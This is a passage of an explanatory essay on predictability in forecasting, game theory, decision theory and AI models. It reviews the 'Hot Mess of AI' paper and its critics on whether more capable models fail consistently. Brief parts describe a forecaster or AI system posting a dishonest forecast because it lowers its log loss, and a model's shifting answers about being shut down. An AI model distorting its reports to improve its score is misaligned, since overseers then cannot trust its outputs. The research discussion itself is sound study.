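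Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties in predicting social events lie in making a correct private prediction. But a forecaster who announces a prediction also has to know how people will react to it, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera considers this a stringent requirement, and notes that forecasters may never find a fixed point (a prediction that stays correct once announced) even if one exists. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasts that a policymaker acts on. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, the best forecast fully accounts for the reaction and is right on average. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, because accepting some average error can reduce the uncertainty that the forecast itself creates.

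Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

When people want to do what others do, there may be several fixed points. If a bank's customers withdraw their money only when they expect most others to, a believed forecast of a run causes one and a believed forecast of calm prevents one. Palacio-Vera uses "trackers" for people who follow others in this way and "hermits" for people who, like the swimmers, avoid what others do. With trackers, a public forecast can be correct even if nobody could have made a correct private one, because its accuracy depends more on whether people believe it than on what the forecaster knows.

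A forecaster with this influence may also have a reason to be dishonest. Suppose the swimmers like company, so that a forecast of p brings a share of 0.2 + 0.6p. The honest forecast is again 50 per cent, which has a log loss of 0.69 per member. If the club posts 80 per cent instead, 68 per cent will come, and the log loss will be 0.67. The forecast is less accurate, but it makes attendance less evenly split and therefore easier to predict. Log loss rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the result. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers this problem for an AI system whose answers change what it is predicting.

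### Giving the contrary device a probability

The box with two lamps has no fixed point because its visitor can predict only red or green, and each prediction makes the other lamp light. Suppose its designer replaces the buttons with a dial for predicting the probability that the red lamp will light. If the visitor sets the dial to p, the box lights the red lamp with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50 per cent is now correct, although a forecast of certainty for either colour is still wrong.

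Scriven claimed that a contrary agent could falsify statistical predictions as easily as individual ones, because if it is told that it will choose a certain way r per cent of the time, it can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. He overlooked the case where r is 50, in which this strategy makes the prediction correct.

An agent with a different response rule can still defy a forecast of 50 per cent. Suppose the box contains nothing random, and lights the green lamp if the dial is at 50 per cent or above and the red lamp if it is below. Its response now jumps, as in the election example, and no setting is a fixed point. The visitor never gives more than a 50 per cent chance to the lamp that lights, so their log loss is at least 0.69, the score for predicting a fair coin. A bystander who can see the dial can predict the lamp with certainty, and so has a log loss of zero.

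The visitor can do somewhat better over many rounds by alternating between 49 and 51 per cent. The red lamp then lights after every forecast of 49 and never after a forecast of 51. Each of the two forecasts is badly calibrated on its own, but the red lamp lights after half of all the forecasts close to 50 per cent. Weak calibration is a standard that treats nearly equal forecasts alike in this way. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, apply it to repeated games where all the players see a public prediction and choose their best response to it. They prove that an algorithm without randomness can make weakly calibrated predictions, and that these predictions are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

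## When does it pay an agent to be unpredictable, and when to be predictable?

Whether an agent gains from being predictable depends on what others will do with the prediction. A footballer taking a penalty wants to hide which corner they will aim for, because a goalkeeper who knew would dive that way. Game theorists reduce this to a simple game called matching pennies. A customer asking for credit, by contrast, wants the shopkeeper to be sure they will pay.

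### Matching pennies

Anna and Ben each put down a penny at the same time, heads or tails up. Anna wins Ben's penny if the two match, and Ben wins Anna's if they differ.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna shows heads | Anna +1, Ben −1 | Anna −1, Ben +1 |
| Anna shows tails | Anna −1, Ben +1 | Anna +1, Ben −1 |

Suppose Anna shows heads with probability p. Ben's average winnings per game are then:

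Showing tails: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Showing heads: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

If p is above 1/2, Ben gains on average by showing tails, and if it is below 1/2, he gains by showing heads. He gains nothing on average from either option only when p is 1/2. The same reasoning applies to Ben's choices, so the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, showing heads half the time.

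If Anna shows heads 60 per cent of the time and Ben notices, he will show tails every time. He will win about 60 of every 100 games and lose 40, so Anna will lose about 20 pennies. Yet she is hardly easier to predict than a fair coin, since the best forecast of her next move has a log loss of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the coin. A small weakness can therefore be expensive if the opponent can exploit it in every game.

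Showing heads exactly half the time is not enough, because a player who alternates heads and tails will lose every game once the opponent spots the pattern. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* tested mice against a computer that looked for such patterns. A mouse licked a spout on its left or right and got water only if the computer had chosen the same side. The computer used the full record of the mouse's choices and rewards to predict its next choice, then picked the other side.

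A player who randomises perfectly breaks even against everybody, including an opponent who always shows heads. To do better, Anna has to predict Ben and act on the prediction, which gives him a pattern to find. If he shows heads 60 per cent of the time, she can win 20 pennies per hundred games by always showing heads, but this makes her completely predictable. The plan works well if Ben never notices, but if he does, he can win every game by showing tails.

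### Buying unpredictability with computation

A person can toss the penny, but a computer program may have no source of true randomness. The forum post *more on predicting agents* suggests that an agent would change its goals as its understanding grew, if only to stop its opponents from exploiting its simplicity. A reader proposed a better solution, in which the agent keeps its goals and uses its extra computing power to generate pseudorandom numbers that its opponents would struggle to compute.

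An agent that can keep a seed secret needs little computing power to be unpredictable. If the opponent can read everything in the agent's memory, the agent needs a calculation that the opponent cannot finish in time. Suppose a program has a minute to choose heads or tails and its opponent runs ten times more slowly. The program could write the results of all the games so far as a row of black and white cells, run Rule 30 from that row for the whole minute, and show heads if the middle cell ends up black. Unless the opponent knows a shortcut, it would need ten minutes to find out which side the program will show. It can't start early, because the starting row includes the result of the previous game.

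In a contest like this, greater intelligence can make an agent harder to predict even though its goal is simple and known to everyone. The advantage is relative, so the program would lose it if its opponent bought an equally fast computer.

### Why two agents cannot out-model each other

Suppose Anna and Ben are programs with unlimited computing power and no randomness, and each has the other's code. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) explain why Anna and Ben cannot both predict each other. If Anna is going to show heads, Ben will foresee this and show tails. But Anna will foresee that and show tails too, so she was not going to show heads after all. The same problem arises if she starts with tails, because for any pair of moves, one of the players would want to change.

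Running each other's code would not help, because the two programs would loop forever. The proof-searching agents described earlier avoided such a loop because they could both cooperate without either having a reason to change. In matching pennies, every pair of definite moves leaves one player with a reason to change.

The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. Giving the machine a device that solves the halting problem doesn't remove the difficulty, because it can then predict any ordinary machine but not every machine with the same device.

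Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI, describes a similar limit in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent that learns by comparing hypotheses has to work with all of them, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent does. The agent therefore cannot include an exact model of itself, or of an opponent as complex as itself, among its hypotheses. At most one of two rivals can model the other exactly.

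### Foster and Young's theorem

Anna and Ben can still hold correct beliefs if they predict probabilities instead of moves. When both know the stakes are a penny each, they can expect each other to show heads half the time. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked whether rational players could learn the right probabilities without knowing how much their opponent valued winning and losing.

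In their example, the players compete for treats instead of money. If both show heads, Ben buys Anna an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Anna shows heads and Ben shows tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. They play once a day, and neither knows the other's tastes.

Suppose that after ten days Ben seems to be alternating, and Anna is confident that he will show tails next. Being rational, she will certainly show tails too. If Ben predicts her well, he will foresee this and show heads, so her forecast will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

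A strictly rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected value. If Ben thinks there is a 12.7 per cent chance that Anna will show heads, he will randomise only if:

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

Here u is the value he puts on each result. The left side is what he expects from showing heads, and the right side is what he expects from showing tails. Ten days of play can go in 4¹⁰, or about a million, different ways, so his beliefs can lead him to at most that many forecasts. Each forecast gives one equation like this. If his tastes could be any real numbers within some range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations exactly is zero. Ben will therefore not randomise, and neither will Anna, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

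This version assumes that the players care only about today's treat. Foster and Young proved a more general theorem for players who may plan ahead. It makes four main assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game for ever. One's gain is the other's loss, apart from small variations in the payoffs, and without those variations every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their actions, as in matching pennies.
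- Chance changes each payoff slightly before the first round, by an amount from a continuous range. Players learn their own payoffs but not their opponent's.
- Each player sees every past move and has no other evidence about the opponent's behaviour.
- Each player always follows the plan with the highest expected value according to their own forecasts. They may care a great deal about the future, as long as they discount it to some extent.

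Under the theorem's definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. The player can still make occasional bad forecasts if they become rare enough. By the theorem, if the changes in payoffs are small, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player will never learn to predict. Play also will not settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

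The result holds for any learning method the players use, however clever. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the unpredictability of rational agents as proved, but they attach a reservation to Yampolskiy's argument about superintelligence. *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning* calls the theorem an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions.

The theorem is about what the players can learn, and an onlooker may still find regularities in their play. For example, if each player in matching pennies assumes that the other will show heads as often as they have in the past, and chooses the best reply, the share of heads approaches one half for both players in the long run. An onlooker could predict that share, although neither player correctly predicts what the other intends to do next.

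The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. Foster and Young's players are hard to predict partly because they will not randomise if one option is better by even a millionth of a penny. Real players might toss a coin in that case, since they would lose almost nothing, and the proof does not cover them.

### Reflective oracles

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more encouraging theorem earlier, in 1993. It shows that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer described such beliefs as containing a grain of truth.

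This condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anna and Ben each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best reply to such a belief is almost always a definite move, heads on some days and tails on others. So neither is using a strategy that the other considered possible. A wider set of hypotheses may not help, because the best replies to those hypotheses may also lie outside the set.

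Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a large set of strategies that avoids this. It contains every strategy that a computer could follow, along with the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. They built the set with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine T outputs 1 greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p, and no if it is below p and T always gives an output. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

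This freedom resolves the paradox of the contrary machine, which asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite. If the oracle answered yes 60 per cent of the time, the machine would output 1 only 40 per cent of the time, so the oracle should always answer no. But if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, and the right answer would be yes. The only consistent oracle answers yes exactly half the time, much as a forecast of 50 per cent was the fixed point for the box with a dial.

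Two agents, Anna and Ben, can use the same oracle to play matching pennies, where Anna wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether heads has a higher expected value than tails, and plays accordingly. If the oracle's answers made Anna favour heads, tails would be strictly better for Ben, so the oracle's answer would make him play tails. Anna would then do better with tails, so the oracle's answer to her would be wrong. The answers are consistent only if both agents show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some such oracle.

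*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to players who have to learn each other's strategies. In repeated matching pennies, players who know the game and care little about future rounds will eventually show heads close to half the time. The paper gives two reasons why this doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Its theory considers only a countable set of games and strategies, so nobody can shift the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

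An agent that doesn't know what game it is playing may fail to exploit a predictable opponent. Leike and colleagues describe two players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two games in three, though either could win every game by learning the other's pattern. Neither experiments, because each started with a strong belief that any change would lead to permanent disaster. Players can avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting for a while as if it were true, and then picking again.

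Reflective oracles show that mutual prediction is logically possible, but no computer can run one. A program can approximate an oracle by repeatedly revising its answers, and each answer will eventually become as accurate as desired, but the program cannot detect when this has happened. The theory also assumes that both players share the same oracle, which determines the equilibrium they play when a game has several, whereas real players have to settle on one themselves.

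### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve. The payoffs might be:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | +1 | −10 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver goes straight at random one time in ten and loses 0.1 on average.

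A driver can do much better by becoming predictable. If the other driver sees her throw her steering wheel out of the window, he knows that she will go straight. He can then swerve and lose 1 or go straight and lose 10, so a sensible driver will swerve and she will win 1. Throwing the wheel out would not help her if he didn't see it.

The other driver loses because he is known to respond sensibly. If he were known to be reckless, or unable to see her car, she would have no reason to give up her steering wheel. His ability to predict her also hurts him, because her commitment works only on someone who can foresee what it will make her do.

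Greater intelligence can put an agent in this driver's position. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts a game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the agent simulates the human and then writes whatever number earns it the most. A human who knows this can write 9. The agent will foresee the 9 and write 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

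The agent could avoid this if people knew that it would refuse less than 5. A human who wrote 9 would then get nothing, so they would do better to write 5. A reputation for refusing can also protect against blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* considers a near-perfect predictor who knows an embarrassing secret and demands $100 to keep quiet. If the blackmailer loses something by making a threat, they have no reason to threaten a person who will predictably refuse to pay.

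### Newcomb's problem

Predictability can also bring a direct reward. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, a predictor puts two closed boxes on a table, and the player may take only the first box or both. The second box always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* describes a predictor that has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

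| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already filled them, so taking the second adds $1,000 whatever is in the first. The argument for taking only the first is that people who do so leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both leave with $1,000. Even with an imperfect predictor, people who take only the first win more on average, as long as it is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time about both kinds of player. At 80 per cent, they average $800,000, compared with $201,000 for people who take both.

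Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. One of them, Schwarz, discusses a version with transparent boxes, where the player can see the million before choosing. He holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice, even though most people who do so end up with $1,000 and nearly all who take one box become millionaires. Both sides can therefore agree that it pays to be someone the predictor expects to take one box, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to give up the extra $1,000.

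### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In the usual version of the problem, the predictor knows more about the player than the player knows about the predictor. Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev considered what would happen if the player had more computing power than the predictor. Their problem is called "agent simulates predictor".

Suppose the agent can think for an hour and the predictor for only a minute. The agent can run a copy of the predictor and learn what is in the first box. Whether that box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the first, so the agent takes both. The predictor cannot repeat the agent's hour of calculation, but it can follow this short argument. It therefore predicts that the agent will take both and leaves the first box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that could not run the predictor, and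 took only the first box because it trusted the prediction, would have got $1,000,000.

The agent also has enough computing power to do the opposite of what was predicted, as in Scriven's argument. It has no reason to do so here, because it would get nothing by taking only the first box when that box is empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions in which agent and predictor search for proofs about each other. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

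In the first version, the agent uses ZFC but can examine only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor can search proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million.

In the second version, the agent and the predictor swap axiom systems and computing power. The agent can now follow the predictor's whole search and learn its conclusion, but the agent's axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. The agent therefore treats the contents of the first box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor proves that the agent will do this and leaves the first box empty.

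These versions differ in the agent's axioms as well as in computing power, and the agent in the second has the weaker axioms. A comment on the post suggests that this agent may be right to take both, since it does not know that the predictor's system is consistent. This weakens the example as evidence that computing power alone can make an agent poorer.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, studies a version without this complication. His agent and predictor both use logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and differ only in how long they can run. With more running time, the method comes to rely on stronger proof systems.

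Demski's remedy is for the agent to choose a policy early and follow it when deciding how to use its later calculations. In the example with the hour and the minute, the agent might choose its policy in the first second. It does not yet know the prediction, but it can recognise that agents with a policy of taking one box tend to find it full. The predictor has time to repeat that first second, so it can see that the agent chose this policy and will fill the box. By the end of the hour the agent will know that the million is there, but it will follow its policy and leave the other $1,000.

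The agent can still use what it learns later in other ways. If the predictor fills the box whenever it sees at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take only that box, the agent can choose a policy of taking only that box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time. Demski also imagines a creator who will run an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. Once it is running, it could decide not to plant them, but a creator who foresaw this would not have run it. An agent that chooses its policy without assuming that it exists will therefore plant the flowers.

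A person without such a program can sometimes get the same result by making a deposit. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes a player who hands over $1,001 and gets it back only by taking one box. Taking both boxes would then gain the player $1,000 but lose the $1,001 deposit. This works only if the player fully understands the situation, and can make the deposit, before learning what is in the boxes.

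### Objections to choosing in advance

Demski calls his proposal a dirty trick, mainly because it does not specify when the agent should choose a policy. If the agent waits too long, it will already know the prediction and may see no reason to take one box. If it chooses too early, its beliefs will be so poor that it may pick a foolish policy. A reader suggested that the agent look for such problems at the very start and immediately decide what to do about them. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs would not be good enough to recognise them.

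Another reader proposed adding an earlier stage that would decide how to make the choice. Martín Soto answered that adding stages gives more protection from harmful knowledge but also gives more control to the least informed stage. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can't know which facts it would be better off ignoring unless it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs. This seems right, though rules of thumb could still work well in the situations an agent is likely to meet.

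Another objection is that the remedy answers a different question. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes calling this approach "commitment theory" because it concerns what to bind oneself to beforehand, whereas philosophers have usually asked what to do once the boxes are on the table. The distinction matters little if the only question is whether an agent benefits from being predictable, but it matters a great deal to an agent that has made no commitment and is looking at a full box.

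Repeated play may also remove the need for special policies. If the predictor will play again and learns from each round, an agent that cares about later rounds has a reason to take one box now, just as a shopkeeper who wants customers to return has a reason to give correct change. This reason disappears in the last round. If both sides know which round is last, the predictor will expect the agent to take both boxes then, so taking one box in the round before will no longer earn the agent anything later. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

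Choosing policies in advance is least helpful when two agents do it against each other. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Each driver wants to adopt a policy of going straight before the other does, so each has a reason to choose as early as possible, while knowing little about the other. If both choose that policy, they crash. A driver who waits to learn the other's choice can avoid the crash, but only by swerving.

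## Do AI models behave more consistently as they become more capable?

In matching pennies, a player varies its moves so that its opponent can't predict them. The answers of AI language models also vary, but usually not for strategic reasons. The models pick each word partly by chance, so a model that gets the same question twice may give two different answers. An observer who asks the question many times can learn how often the model gives each answer, but still not know which one will come next.

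This variation also affects predictions of outcomes, because an observer can use an agent's goal to predict where its actions will lead only if the agent pursues the same goal each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how AI models fail to do what their developers want. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

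### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the average of all the attempts, and variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average. Kitchen scales that always read 50 grams too high have bias but no variance. Scales that read 50 grams too high or too low at random have variance but no bias. For squared errors, the parts add up exactly:

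error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

In one experiment, a model repairs a faulty program, and automatic tests check the result. Each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the model's repairs pass one of the tests in 27 of 30 attempts, an average score of 0.9. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90 per cent.

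| Passes in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. For a set of tests, it is roughly the chance that a model that fails a test on one attempt would pass it on another.

### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, whose weights anyone can download. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

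The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also attempted 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench and answered questions about their attitudes to topics such as being shut down. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times.

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set. Some of the measured variance may therefore come from the changing examples, and an observer who could see the prompt might have predicted that part. The main results for the Claude and OpenAI models use a version of the multiple-choice questions in which the model gives a probability for each option, so it can express doubt without picking an answer at random. The bias and variance in these results are components of log loss rather than squared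 error, but squared error gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning they usually prompted, divided them into equal groups, and found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length at nearly the same rate in Qwen3 models of every size, though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On the programming tasks, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise.

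Models reason for longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong, but variance need not account for a larger share of the error. A model that failed every hard task in the same way each time would have zero error-incoherence on those tasks. This answers a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who thought the result was trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes.

To separate reasoning length from question difficulty, the researchers also split each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

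Another critic pointed out that the questions themselves could produce this pattern. A question might have a short plausible argument for only one option but long plausible arguments for several. Attempts with long reasoning would then spread across more options, whichever model was answering. Even if the correlation holds, this makes it weaker evidence about how models work.

Users can also limit how much some models reason. Raising this limit improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself caused inconsistency, a higher limit should have increased error-incoherence. Instead, a model may write for unusually long because its reasoning has already gone wrong. An unusually long attempt could still warn an observer that another attempt may end differently.

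When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. Someone who saw only one attempt could easily have formed a firm but mistaken view of the model's attitude.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but rose on the hardest, although the upward trend was noisy.

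The share of error due to variance could rise while the models improved because bias fell faster than variance. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard ones. The larger models no longer made many of the mistakes that the smaller ones made every time, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes were ones that another attempt would have avoided.

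The researchers repeated the test with two other families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions again tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

Combining several attempts made the models more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, averaging n attempts divided the variance by n and did not change the bias. If one attempt has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04, its error-incoherence is 67 per cent. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to 33 per cent. This works well for exam questions, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with other attempts.

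### A model trained to be an optimiser

The researchers also built a toy system to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. A simple program moved down a four-dimensional mathematical valley, which curves fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another, by taking small steps in the steepest downhill direction. They recorded 20,000 of these descents and trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each step from the current position.

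Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. The bias was the distance between the lowest point of the valley and the average endpoint, and the variance was the scatter of the endpoints. Larger models ended closer to the bottom. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

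Unlike the others, this experiment measures variance between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so a second walk from the same starting point would have followed the same path. An observer with a copy of the model could therefore have predicted every step.

### What the share hides

Because error-incoherence is a proportion, a model can score higher on it while varying less. Consider two models with these results on the same benchmark:

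| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 67% |

Model B has much higher error-incoherence than model A, but its answers vary less than half as much and are right much more often.

For someone trying to predict the models, the amount of variance matters more than its share of the error. Suppose an observer knows from past attempts how often a model gives each answer to a question. Using those frequencies as the forecast of its next answer gives the lowest expected squared error, which equals the variance, so the observer will do better with model B. Similarly, in the programming tests, a program that passes 27 times in 30 is just as easy to predict as one that passes 3 times in 30, although their error-incoherence is 90 and 10 per cent respectively.

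By this standard, the results suggest that larger models are easier to predict. Hägele and colleagues note in a blog post about the paper that bias and variance both drop as models grow. The larger models were therefore more consistent overall, even where inconsistency made up a larger share of their remaining error.

### The survey behind the idea

The paper grew out of a 2023 survey by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents behave less coherently. To test it, he asked four people to list AI models, animals and other organisms, famous humans, and institutions. Five people then ranked all sixty entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed set of goals accounts for an entity's behaviour. He did not tell them his hypothesis.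 Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The survey measures opinions, and the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely with one another. They may also have been judging simplicity. A thermostat's behaviour fits a single goal almost perfectly, while a large company has thousands of projects, some of which conflict. An observer who can't follow a clever agent's reasons may also mistake a good plan for confusion, as human professionals did with AlphaGo's early moves, so the rankings may partly reflect how hard more intelligent agents are to understand.

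### The critics

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, the user RobertM objected first to the paper's vocabulary. The original version called its measure simply "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively, but a model can score close to 100 per cent on this measure while making almost no errors, as in RobertM's example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to every question would score zero and count as perfectly coherent.

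One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a later comment on the same post, the team apologised for the blog post accompanying the paper, which they had put together much more hastily than the paper itself.

RobertM also thought that the paper exaggerated the effect of size. He argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that several of the apparent exceptions looked like noise. With Gemma 3 on MMLU, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The later reply said that two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence.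 But those two were the survey and the toy optimiser, and the third, the only one to use ordinary language models, gave mixed results. The revised blog post calls the relationship "inconsistent", which fits the evidence.

The toy optimiser doesn't settle the matter either, because the measure counts both having the wrong goal and being unable to follow the path as bias. RobertM points out that these are different, and that a small model that ends up in the wrong place lacks the ability.

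Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves through many possible internal states as it writes, and of all the systems that could do this, only an extremely small fraction would steer towards a fixed goal. RobertM replied with an answer from Claude, which pointed out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those without difficulty. The paper's side agreed, but said that developers have to work for every useful property. This leaves open whether training makes a model pursue goals consistently before or after it gives the model the right goals.

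A commenter who defended the paper offered a better argument for its relevance. If a very capable model had the wrong goal, it would usually know the best way to achieve it and would do the same thing each time. Its failures should then be consistent, and inconsistent failures are some evidence that the model has no such goal. The commenter made an exception for cases where randomising serves the agent as well as any fixed choice. Another commenter thought this exception important, because a player who follows the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies would look highly incoherent.

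*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another forum post, argues that one number covers failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for a fact it needs, or it may understand the situation and still choose badly because of a gap in its training. The post suggests repeating the important information just before the decision. If the model then gets it right, it had probably lost track. It predicts that losing track is the main reason errors become less consistent over long tasks, but gives no measurements. If that is correct, an observer who knew what the model had lost track of could predict many failures that now look random.

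### Consistency in agents

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency in a way that avoids the problem with shares. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is:

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 27 of 30 attempts scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds in 3 of 30. The score depends only on the amount of variance, so having little bias doesn't lower it.

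They also compare which kinds of action an agent takes on different attempts, and in what order. An agent that always books the right flight but searches a different set of websites each time has a predictable outcome and unpredictable actions. Whether this is a fault depends on the job. An auditor may need to know the steps, whereas a novelist using a model for ideas may want as much variety as possible.

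Across 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent between attempts as larger ones. The overall reliability score also includes how well agents cope with changed conditions and how accurately they state their confidence, so its slow growth does not reflect consistency alone.

Unclear instructions explain some of the variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents that operate a computer became more reliable when their instructions were clearer. But they could still behave differently on repeated attempts at a well-specified task, perhaps because they chose a different plan each time. The paper therefore tests whether guidance drawn from their earlier attempts makes them more consistent.

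### Different models make similar mistakes

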